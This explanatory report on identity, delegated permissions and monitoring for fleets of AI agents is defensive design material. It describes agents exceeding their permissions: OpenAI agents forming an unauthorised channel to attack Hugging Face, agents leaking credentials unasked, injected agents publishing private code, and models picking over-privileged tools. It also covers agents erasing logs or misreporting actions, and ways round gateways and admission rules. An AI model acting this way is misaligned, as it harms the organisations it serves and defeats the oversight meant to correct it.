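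### When someone else controls the infrastructure

South objects that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where a workload runs. Agents often work across organisations, and an outside service cannot inspect the machines behind a request. South therefore considers existing methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation, but not for one that works across organisations.

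The objection matters little for the repair fleet, whose owner controls the cluster, but much more for a product such as Drift. A customer could have checked a signed statement that a request came from Drift's software, but the evidence for that statement would have come from Drift's cloud environment, which the attacker had already entered.

Kasselman and colleagues propose a way for an agent to carry its identity to another organisation. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to the other organisation's authorisation server, which issues a new token that the other organisation controls. That organisation can give the new token narrow permissions and a short lifetime, but it still has to trust the agent's home organisation to identify the requesting program correctly.

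South also describes agents that manage their own keys under globally unique identifiers. A stranger can then verify, without trusting anyone's infrastructure, that today's agent holds the same key as yesterday's. But this doesn't show which software is using the key or who is responsible for it.

The problem can also arise inside a company. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes agents that run on employees' own computers under the employees' accounts. Such agents are hard to include in a central registry, and people often store the agents' keys in local files. NIST suggests running the agents inside a tightly controlled container. This limits what the agents can access, but an issuer gets weaker evidence from a container that the employee administers than from one on a cluster that the employee cannot change.

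### Tokens tied to a key

A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so many attackers can use one stolen token at once. Biometric Update summarises the evaluation organisation METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information.

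A key-bound token is useless to a thief who lacks the key. Kasselman and colleagues describe a version for workloads. The issuer gives agent 047 an identity token that contains its name and public key. For each request, the runtime creates a short-lived proof token and signs it with the private key. The proof contains its intended audience, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token.

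The repository server verifies the issuer's signature on the identity token, then uses the token's public key to verify the proof. It also checks that the fingerprint matches and that it has not seen the unique number before. A thief who finds the identity token in a log file cannot create a new proof. A thief who also intercepts a proof must use it before it expires, and the server will reject it if it has already seen that proof's number.

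In another method, the runtime signs the request itself, which also prevents anyone from altering the signed parts in transit. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a signature over a request's path does not protect the server's name unless it also covers the name. Without this protection, an attacker might redirect a request from a test server to the live one if both accept the same key and path.

Mutual TLS also requires the private key, but it proves identity only for one connection. Many companies put their servers behind a proxy that ends each connection and opens a new one. The server then receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's, whereas a signed proof can pass through the proxy intact.

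An attacker inside the runtime can get around all these methods, because the runtime can use the key. If the key is in ordinary memory, the attacker may copy it and use it elsewhere. If it is in a security chip, the attacker cannot extract it, but the chip will sign whatever the runtime submits.

### How long a stolen token works

If a token is equally likely to be stolen at any moment of its lifetime, it has on average half that lifetime left when the thief takes it. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token. The average exposure is therefore 8,640 times as long for the 90-day token.

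The benefit also depends on how quickly the thief acts. A token with lifetime L, stolen at a random moment, still works after a delay of d with probability 1 − d/L, if d is less than L. If the thief needs an hour to find a use for the token, a 15-minute token has always expired, while a 90-day token still works 99.95% of the time. Automated thefts can be much faster. The copying job at Cloudflare took just over three minutes, and a 15-minute token would outlast a job of that length in nearly 80% of thefts.

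Agents replace tokens before they expire so that their work isn't interrupted. If they replace a 15-minute token after 12 minutes, the token in use has between 3 and 15 minutes left, or 9 on average. An attacker who can choose when to steal a token will take a new one and get the full 15 minutes.

None of this stops an attacker who still controls the runtime. If an attacker controls agent 047's runtime for 30 days and the runtime renews its token every 12 minutes, all 3,600 renewals succeed because the evidence about the container has not changed. When the company shuts the runtime down, the attacker loses access within 15 minutes, provided that nobody can renew the token from elsewhere. If tokens lasted 90 days, the attacker could copy a new one before the shutdown and keep access for almost another 90 days, unless the company revoked it.

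Short lifetimes therefore reduce exposure only after the company removes an attacker. To shorten the attack, the company can have the issuer refuse renewal when a monitoring service raises an alarm, or replace each runtime with a clean copy after every task. Refusing renewal ends access within 15 minutes, even at services that never check a list of revoked tokens.

Shorter token lifetimes also put more load on the issuer. With a new token every 12 minutes, 200 agents need 24,000 tokens a day for each service they use, compared with about two a day for 90-day tokens. If the issuer fails, the first agents lose access after three minutes and the last after 15. Halving the token lifetime would double the requests and halve the time available to repair the issuer.

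### Keeping secrets where the model cannot read them

A model can repeat any text in its input. If that text includes an API key, a hostile instruction may cause the model to put the key in a web request or a public comment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials or any others that the agent's tools need.

In 2026, the identity company Okta tested how agents handle secrets. Its researchers spent several months on agents that combined the open-source platform OpenClaw with various models, according to the security news outlet SC Media. Some agents disclosed passwords, API keys and access tokens. One entered every credential it held into a form, although nobody had asked for them. Another handed over a token and only then warned that someone should revoke it.

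These individual cases do not show how often agents disclose secrets, and Okta sells products for controlling agents' access. But the agent that gave its warning too late shows that recognising a risk is not enough to prevent disclosure, whereas withholding a secret from an agent does prevent the agent from disclosing it.

A **secret broker** is a separate program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that works this way on Kubernetes. Each running agent has its own pod, where one container runs the process that calls the model and others run the tool servers. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server, and never to the container that calls the model.

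In the repair fleet, agent 047 might need to read a bug report from an outside tracking service that accepts only API keys. The model outputs a request for report 512, and the agent process passes it to the tool server. The tool server adds the API key, contacts the tracking service and returns the report's text. The key never enters the model's input, and the agent cannot find it by running commands in its own container.

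The separation has to cover files and memory as well as processes. If the broker runs under the same user account as the agent and keeps its key in an ordinary file, an agent with command-line access can read the key. Error messages can also expose the key if a tool server returns a failed request in full.

A broker prevents an agent from disclosing a key, but not from misusing the access the key provides. If the tracking key permits deletion and the tool server offers a delete function, a misled agent can delete reports without ever seeing the key. The tool server should therefore offer only the operations the task needs. The shared local connection may also let a compromised tool server send requests to other tool servers in the same pod, unless those servers check who is calling.

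Where the broker runs also affects how many credentials an attacker can reach. A single broker for the whole fleet would hold the credentials for all 50 repositories, and a flaw in it could expose them all. Agyn's tool servers run separately in each agent's pod, so an attacker who takes over a tool server gets only the secrets in that server's container.

Agyn also gives an agent a new certificate each time it starts. By default, the platform stops the pod and deletes its network identity after five minutes without activity. Agyn keeps the agent's files and conversation history and attaches them to the next pod. Hostile text in that history can mislead the new copy, even though the copy has a new and valid identity. For a clean restart, the company would also have to discard or check the saved files and history.

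Benkovich and Valkov, who work at the company behind Agyn, compare it with four other platforms and say that only Agyn fully isolates both credentials and tool servers. Their paper describes a design and reports no attacks against it, so it does not show how well the isolation would withstand one.

### Credentials in current use

Many organisations still give agents long-lived or shared credentials. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and 21.9% treat them as independent identities.

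The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or settings files. Of the developers who used agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident connected with excessive permissions for non-human identities. Non-human identities include ordinary programs, so agents may not have caused all of these incidents.

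GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public code changes on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* also reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Code changes made with the coding agent Claude Code contained secrets at about twice the usual rate. The article attributes this to faster development rather than a fault in one product.

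Both companies sell remedies for the problems they measure, and 1Password is building a credential broker for agents. The survey records only what staff believe and are willing to report. GitGuardian's total covers every kind of software and does not show how many of the secrets still worked or belonged to agents. The 24,008 secrets in tool settings are more direct evidence of the habit that brokers and attestation are supposed to replace.

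### Standards still in progress

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. Its record shows that by September 2026 the IETF working group that adopted it had replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for "Agent Identity Management System", Kasselman and colleagues' name for the whole set of functions from naming an agent to checking that the rules work.

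The July version requires credentials to have an expiry time and recommends that they be short-lived, but it sets no maximum lifetime. It also requires no particular form of attestation, so two companies could both follow it while one issues credentials based on hardware evidence and the other relies on an operator's unverified statement. Anyone running a service that receives credentials from another company therefore still has to find out how that company issues them. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged an earlier version promising on agent identity but criticised it for leaving important security questions unresolved.

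NIST's project is less advanced than its publications might suggest. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, and on 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a list of ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it serves, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

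The principles will guide demonstrations with commercial products, and NIST plans to publish a practical guide with example designs. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, one demonstration will identify and authorise agents in software development and operations, work similar to the repair fleet's. The programme for a talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments and gives no closing date. The "SI" in its title stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.

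## Permissions when an agent acts for a user or another agent

Maria, an engineer, asks agent 047 to fix a bug. When the agent later writes to a repository, its credential proves which agent is calling. The repository server also has to determine whom the agent is working for, and whether to apply Maria's permissions, the agent's, or some combination of the two.

### Impersonation and delegation

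*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for one party to act for another. In **impersonation**, the agent receives a credential that names only the user, so a service that accepts it cannot tell the agent from the user. In **delegation**, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the agent and the user.

If agent 047 changes a file in repository B, the repository server's log would contain one of these entries:

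| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| User | maria | maria |
| Acting agent | (none) | agent-047 |
| Action | write, repository B | write, repository B |

Suppose a malicious bug report caused the change. The impersonation entry doesn't show that software was involved, so investigators may start by questioning Maria about an edit she never made. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) warn in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that this confusion spreads to every later log. The delegation entry identifies agent 047, which the company can block without locking Maria out.

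Kubernetes has a feature called user impersonation that falls between the two. The agent authenticates as itself and asks the cluster to apply Maria's permissions. According to Narasimha, the cluster's audit log then records both names. The agent needs a permission to impersonate users, and that permission should list the users it may impersonate.

### The confused deputy

The Five Eyes agencies' imaginary purchasing agent is an example of a "confused deputy", a term from a paper that Norm Hardy published in 1988. Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler was allowed to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the system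 allowed the compiler to write to it, which destroyed the billing records.

The access check worked as designed. The compiler had its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the output, but it could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file.

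An agent can become a confused deputy in ordinary conversation. Suppose Tom, a contractor, may read only one repository, while a company-wide help agent may read all 50. Tom asks the agent how the payment code, which is in a different repository, stores card numbers. The agent fetches the code with its own token and explains it to him, so Tom learns about code he may not read without anyone stealing a credential or planting hostile text. The company could describe Tom's limits in the agent's prompt, but the model would then be making the access decision, and Tom could persuade it by claiming that his manager had approved the request.

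### Exchanging a user's token for a delegated one

Token exchange lets a company give the agent a credential that names both parties. For Maria's bug, it would work as follows:

1. Maria signs in, and the application she is using obtains a token for her. It passes the token to agent 047's runtime along with the task.
2. The runtime sends a request to the company's authorisation server. The field `subject_token` contains Maria's token, and `actor_token` contains the agent's own. The field `audience` names the repository server, and `scope` lists the permissions the agent wants, such as writing to repository B.
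3. The server authenticates the runtime, verifies both tokens and decides whether its policy lets this agent act for Maria with that scope.
4. The server returns a new token. Its `sub` (subject) field names Maria and its `act` (actor) field names agent 047. If the server grants a different scope from the one requested, the reply must include the scope it granted.
5. The runtime presents the new token to the repository server, which reads both names before it allows the write.

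The standard makes delegation optional. It requires a subject token but not an actor token, and it lets the server determine whether to issue a token that names both the subject and the actor. A company that wants both names in its logs has to configure the server to require them.

Other choices can widen access by accident. A server may accept requests without authenticating the program that sends them, but Jones and colleagues warn that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others. A request that lists two services and two permissions asks for both permissions at both services, which may be more than the agent needs. The exchange also leaves Maria's original token valid, and revoking that token later may not cancel the new one. This is another reason to keep delegated tokens short-lived, like the one in the standard's example, which lasts a minute.

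### Calculating the overlap

The standard provides fields for the two names but leaves the company to decide how to combine their permissions. Narasimha recommends the intersection, meaning only what both the user and the agent may do. If Maria may use repositories A, B and C, and the agent may use B, C and D, then:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Maria cannot use the agent to get into repository D, and an attacker who misleads the agent cannot use Maria's identity to get into repository A. The calculation must cover actions as well as repositories. If Maria may only read C, the agent may only read C while working for her, even if its own permissions allow it to write there.

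Now suppose agent 047 gives part of the job to a sub-agent and allows it to use only B. The sub-agent's own identity has permission for B and C because it also does other work. If the repository server considers only Maria's permissions and the sub-agent's, it calculates {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C} = {B, C}, and the sub-agent has regained C. The server must also include what agent 047 had and what it chose to pass on:

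{B, C} ∩ {B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

If every new token contains only permissions from the previous one, access can shrink along the chain but never grow. To enforce this, the authorisation server must base the sub-agent's token on agent 047's delegated token. If the sub-agent obtains Maria's original token, it can start a new exchange and ask for C. Runtimes should therefore never pass a user's original token to a sub-agent.

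The limit to B has to appear in the token's scope, because a list of earlier actors does not enforce it. Token exchange allows such a list inside the `act` field, but services are supposed to base their decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones only as information. The standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the list across successive exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

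### Transaction tokens along a chain of services

One request often causes several more. The repository server may call a storage service, which calls an indexing service, and each needs the identity of whoever started the work. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the identities of the user and the workload, and the details of the authorised action, through every service in one trust domain (a group of systems with a common security policy).

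*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the agent's name to the transaction token. In its example, an outside agent buys 100 Microsoft shares for Alice. The gateway at the edge of the trading company's network sends the agent's access token to an issuing service and receives a transaction token, which expires after five minutes. The transaction token contains a transaction number, Alice's name in `sub`, the agent's name in `act`, and the order itself: buy, MSFT, 100. A compromised service between the gateway and the trading service cannot change 100 to 10,000 in the token without invalidating the signature, but this protects the order only if the trading service compares the order it receives with the signed details.

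A service can request a replacement token during the transaction, but the new token must keep the same user and transaction number. Raut also forbids changes to `act`. When an internal agent takes over part of the work, its name goes into a separate field for the current actor and onto a list of the agents involved so far. A service that reads only `act` would therefore attribute a sub-agent's action to the agent that started the chain.

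In a fleet, `act` may also fail to identify the individual agent. By default, the issuing service fills it with the client ID from the agent's access token. The *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another proposal, treats the client ID as the name of a registered application, which may differ from the actor using it. If all 200 repair agents share one registration, `act` would name the repair program and not agent 047. Raut's proposal lets the issuer copy an existing `act` value instead, which a fleet would need to do.

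The proposal also rates how well each agent has proved the integrity of its software and machine. If a poorly verified outside agent calls a well-protected internal one, the transaction keeps the lower rating. This prevents what Raut calls "identity laundering", in which an untrusted agent gains trust by sending its request through a trusted one. The rating does not affect which repositories an agent may use, so it would not stop the sub-agent from regaining access to C.

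The base proposal for transaction tokens is an IETF working group draft, as of its July 2026 version. The extension for agents is an individual draft by Raut, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November.

### Own rights, borrowed rights or the overlap

Giving an agent its own permissions works well for scheduled jobs. If agent 047 updates old software packages at 03:00 every night, no user is present to delegate access. The company can give the job its own identity, with access only to the repositories and actions it needs, and the log will name the agent. This works badly when an agent serves several people. If Maria may use repositories A, B and C, and Tom may now use C and D, the agent needs access to all four to serve both. Maria can then use the agent to reach D, and Tom can use it to reach A and B, which is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler.

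An agent that uses Maria's rights cannot give her access to D, but any text that misleads the agent could make it do anything Maria can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of personal token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools. In 2025, security researchers reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could make such an assistant read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

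Borrowed rights are also awkward for the nightly job. The company would have to store a credential that works while Maria is asleep. Token exchange permits this, but the job might fail when she leaves the company or gain new access when she is promoted. An agent that borrows rights from several users must hold a token for each of them, so an attacker who takes over its runtime can use them all. The Drift attacker gained access to hundreds of customers in a similar way.

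The overlap gives the agent no more access than either party has, and the company can recalculate it for each user. When no user is present, there is no overlap to calculate. The company can either give the nightly job its own identity with narrow permissions or have the job's owner approve a limited delegation with an end date. Either way, anyone who can edit the job's instructions or plant text that it reads may be able to control how it uses its access.

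An overlap check also cannot control what an agent remembers. If the agent reads repository D for Tom and then answers a question from Maria in the same session, it can repeat D's contents to her without making a request that any server would refuse. An agent with several users therefore needs a separate session and separate memory for each user.

Limiting every agent to the overlap between its permissions and its user's would block some legitimate work, because some services exist to do things their users cannot do directly. Hardy's compiler had to record statistics in a directory closed to its users, and a support worker may reasonably ask an agent to restart a server that the worker cannot log in to. The company can handle such cases with a narrow tool that uses the agent's own authority, accepts only a server's name, and can only restart that server.

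The overlap is the best default for users' requests. For scheduled jobs and these special tools, the agent is best given narrow rights of its own. Borrowing a user's full rights is hard to justify unless a service accepts only the user's credential.

### Where to put the check

An instruction in the prompt that Maria may not use D is just text to the model, and other text can override it. A check in ordinary runtime code is more predictable, but an attacker who takes over the process can skip it. Oswal and Cadeddu add that the same team usually changes the agent and its internal checks in the same release, so one mistake can break both.

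Outside the runtime, there are three common places for an enforcement point:

- A **gateway** receives tool calls from many agents and passes on those it allows. It can consider the user, agent, tool and values together, and hold a call until a person approves it.
- A **tool server** performs the operation and can leave out dangerous functions altogether.
- A **platform rule** runs inside the system that owns the resource, such as the repository server or the Kubernetes API server. It may not know about the task or the user, but every change must pass through it.

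A gateway can control only the calls that agents send to it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent runtimes to a gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The models performed the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. The company has to either disable such tools or both block network connections that bypass the gateway and keep useful credentials off the agent's machine.

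Any of these checks must examine the values in a call as well as the tool's name. Suppose agent 047 may call `write_file`, which takes a repository, a file path and the new contents. If nothing limits those values, the agent can correct a spelling mistake in B's documentation, but it can also rewrite B's build script, which could give access to the build pipeline. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of a network rule that lets an agent contact a payments service but does not limit which payments it can make.

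A useful rule for `write_file` would list the permitted repositories and folders. It must also resolve each path before checking it, because `docs/../build.sh` appears to be in the documentation folder but is outside it. A general shell tool is much harder to control, since its single argument is a whole program. The company would do better to replace it with several narrow tools where it can.

### The rule against scaling to zero

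In Kubernetes, a record called a deployment specifies how many copies, or replicas, of a program should run. Changing the number to zero stops the program. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change deployments but cannot restrict the numbers it chooses. Narasimha fills this gap with an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to a change before storing it. The rule works in four steps:

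1. It examines requests to create, update or delete deployments and a related type of record, including requests to the separate "scale" endpoint, which changes only the number of replicas.
2. It applies only if the authenticated account belongs to the namespace (a named section of the cluster) called "agents".
3. It rejects changes to the agents' own namespace or the cluster's control systems, all deletions, and any replica count of zero.
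4. If a check fails, Kubernetes refuses the request and records the refusal. It also refuses the request if it cannot evaluate the rule.

The gateway in the same design also forbids scaling to zero. If an attacker steals an agent's token and sends a request to scale to zero straight to the Kubernetes API, the request bypasses the gateway, but the API server recognises the agent's account and rejects it.

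The rule as printed misses some requests, however. In Narasimha's design, the tool servers hold the Kubernetes credentials and run in a different namespace. If a faulty gateway allows a harmful call, the call arrives under the tool server's account, which the condition in step 2 does not match. Narasimha recommends elsewhere that such rules also cover tool accounts. The condition also fails to match when an agent uses Kubernetes' user impersonation, because the API server then evaluates the request under the impersonated user's name.

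The zero check also allows any request that omits the replica count. Kubernetes sets a missing count to one for an ordinary deployment, but its data format for the scale endpoint can omit a count of zero, so the rule may allow the scale-to-zero requests it was written to stop. Even a corrected rule would let an agent cut a busy service from 20 replicas to one. Narasimha presents his policies as illustrations and reports no tests of them.

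### The aiAuthZ evaluation

Kodathala built and tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Each user signs every message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a fingerprint of the message, a single-use number and the time, and by default the gateway accepts it for 300 seconds. The gateway ties each session to one user, and every tool call must cite the latest verified message. The gateway then checks the user's role, the values in the call and a rate limit. It would not verify web page text posing as a message from the owner, because the text would lack the owner's signature.

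The main experiment gave 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from a study of real agents, with dangerous tools available. Each model ran each scenario five times, and Kodathala counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any of the five runs. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Fable 5 refused every attack, while Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call succeeded, and each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

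The gateway treated the caller as a non-owner, and its policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges that such a policy is bound to block those tools, so the zero shows only that the software applied its rules consistently, whichever model made the call.

A second experiment gives better evidence for checking the user's identity. In nine case studies, the full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only the values in each call blocked four. The other five attacks used tools that the owner could legitimately use, so checking values alone could not distinguish the owner from an impostor. A version with delegation tokens and no rules on values blocked none. Kodathala wrote these simplified versions to represent competing designs and did not run the original systems.

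He also tested two models on 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack. Even without a defence, neither model completed an attack, but both made calls that served the attacker, seven in total. The gateway blocked all seven because it allowed payments only to known recipients. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. User signatures made no difference because the hostile text was steering an agent that was working for the real user.

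That is the design's most important limit for the repair fleet. If a bug report misled an agent, only the rules on values and rates would constrain it. A series of calls can also cause harm even when each call is permitted.

### When agents choose more powerful tools than they need

Rules on users and values still leave the agent to choose among permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models make that choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had one task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were standard tools, and three had greater privileges, such as administrator access or the ability to bypass approval. The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

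The researchers counted a model as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had an untried standard tool. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors were a major cause. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one standard tool and in 35 more after trying two.

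Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. One such method reduced the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Using an administrator's tool for a legitimate task does not look like a harmful request.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the scenarios with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They labelled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In another condition, they also instructed the models to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools. The table shows over-privileged selection for the seven models in both studies, and how often they finished the task without any powerful tool.

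| Model | Original study | Rerun, no labels | Rerun, labels | Rerun, labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool: no labels → labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
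| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% → 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% → 12.7% |

The labels alone often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged selection fell by half, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 73.0% of scenarios, compared with 77.2% without labels. It tried all three standard tools once before using a powerful one, and the main measure does not count powerful tools used after that point. A model can also score low on this measure without finishing its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without labels.

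Llama-3.1-8B's result was 55.9% in one study and 12.9% in the other, which shows how much the test setup can matter. Parkinson and colleagues used a different tool order and different software to run the model, and Llama often called tools that did not exist. The scenarios are also artificial, because real tasks rarely offer six interchangeable tools. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how often a working fleet would use excessive access. But they show that some models use unnecessary power when it is available, so the company should remove powerful tools that a task does not require.

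### Elastic least privilege

The access an agent needs may change during a task. For example, an agent may need only to read code while it looks for a fault, then need write access to fix it. Asking a person to approve each increase in access is a weak safeguard if people approve nearly every request. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, according to its developer.

In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and receive more temporarily. The agent's owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, such as having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out in the same session. Once the agent has read sensitive data, that counts toward this ceiling for the rest of the session, even after the permission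 expires, because the model's input may still contain the data.

Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills over time. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, and the agent can borrow them for up to 60 and 20 minutes respectively. The cost per minute is the total weight multiplied by a factor that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

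cost per minute = total weight × 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

Suppose the agent has read a public bug report, so one of the three forbidden elements is present. Borrowing permission to read the code then uses 1 × 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units of the budget per minute. Adding permission to write to a public repository introduces a second element and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 1/(1 − 2/3) = 12 units per minute. Repeated requests use more. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all the borrowed permissions, whatever the model does.

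In a simulated attack, a malicious issue contained instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gained read access to eight private repositories and kept access to each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget ran out. The ceiling blocked both of its attempts to publish the code. The budget did much less to protect the code, since an agent can copy a repository in seconds.

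The simulation illustrates the design but does not test it with a real model. The design's guarantees require the issuer to control every credential the agent can use and to label sensitive data and outside connections correctly. One forgotten token would let the agent act without spending any of its budget. The authors also hoped that agents would choose cheaper permissions if they could see the costs. The October experiment tested part of that idea, with visible costs and no budget. Its results suggest that a company should rely on the enforced limits and treat visible costs as a modest aid.

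## What monitoring services may read, write and stop

A misled repair agent with narrow permissions can still damage repository 12 with a write that every enforcement point allows. The company therefore also needs a record of what each agent did and a way to interrupt any agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe how an agent can destroy logs. In their example, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

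### Four powers

Monitoring involves four powers: submitting records, reading them, changing or deleting them, and stopping an agent. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, tells organisations to specify whether each process, role and user may read, write, append to or delete log records. The repair company could divide the powers like this:

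| Power | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Submit records | Each runtime, the gateway and the repository server, under their own identities | Can add records but not read them back |
| Read records | The analysis program | Read-only, across all ten teams |
| Change or delete records | No running service | Records expire after 18 months; earlier deletion needs two people |
| Stop an agent | A small stop service, at the request of the analysis program or an on-call engineer | Can suspend agents but not start or reconfigure them |

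Agents do not need to read the log, which may contain code and secrets from other teams' work. Under the Five Eyes agencies' rule, agents get no write access to logs, but a runtime can still report its actions by sending records to a collector, a separate program that adds them to the log. The collector should take the sender's name from the authenticated connection and the arrival time from its own clock. Otherwise, agent 047 could submit backdated records in agent 048's name.

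The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* warns that many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of storage. A compromised agent that can add records could therefore erase evidence by submitting millions of junk records, unless the collector gives each identity a quota. The same guidance notes that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, which is why the table includes the expiry period it does.

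NIST offers a two-person rule for deleting logs. It also recommends that only some privileged users manage the logs, because administrators whose own actions are logged could alter the evidence. The people who run the company's identity provider should therefore not run its log store.

### Why a runtime must not edit its own record

Suppose the log for agent 047 shows nothing unusual. This is evidence that the agent has behaved properly only to the extent that a clean log is less likely when an attacker controls the agent. If the attacker can edit the log, it will look clean either way, so investigators learn nothing from it. If the attacker cannot edit it, and it would reveal 90% of attacks, a clean log is ten times as likely without an attack as with one (a probability of 1 against 0.1).

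A runtime may therefore add records but never edit them. The store must also be out of reach of anyone who takes over the runtime's machine or the cloud account it runs in. NIST recommends keeping records on a physically separate system or component, and lists using a different operating system as a further option, so that one flaw does not expose both.

Records must also leave the runtime quickly, because an attacker can change any that are still on its disk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Information security manual* (September 2026) tells organisations to send events to a central store as soon as possible after they occur.

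### Missing and false records

A compromised agent can leave actions out of its reports or invent them, and an append-only store will preserve a false record just as it would a true one. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents a log design for machines that an attacker might take over. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, acknowledges that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

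The company can reduce this problem by also recording actions at places the agent does not control. In Narasimha's design, every action passes through the gateway or the Kubernetes API server, which logs it. A single trace connects the user's request, the model call, the tool call and any human approval. If agent 047 reports one write to repository 12 while the gateway and the repository server each record two, the missing report is a warning. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. The comparison requires a shared task number and some allowance for records that arrive late.

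If calls to the model also pass through the gateway, the company can match each tool call with the model output that triggered it. A tool call with no matching output suggests that an attacker is operating the runtime directly.

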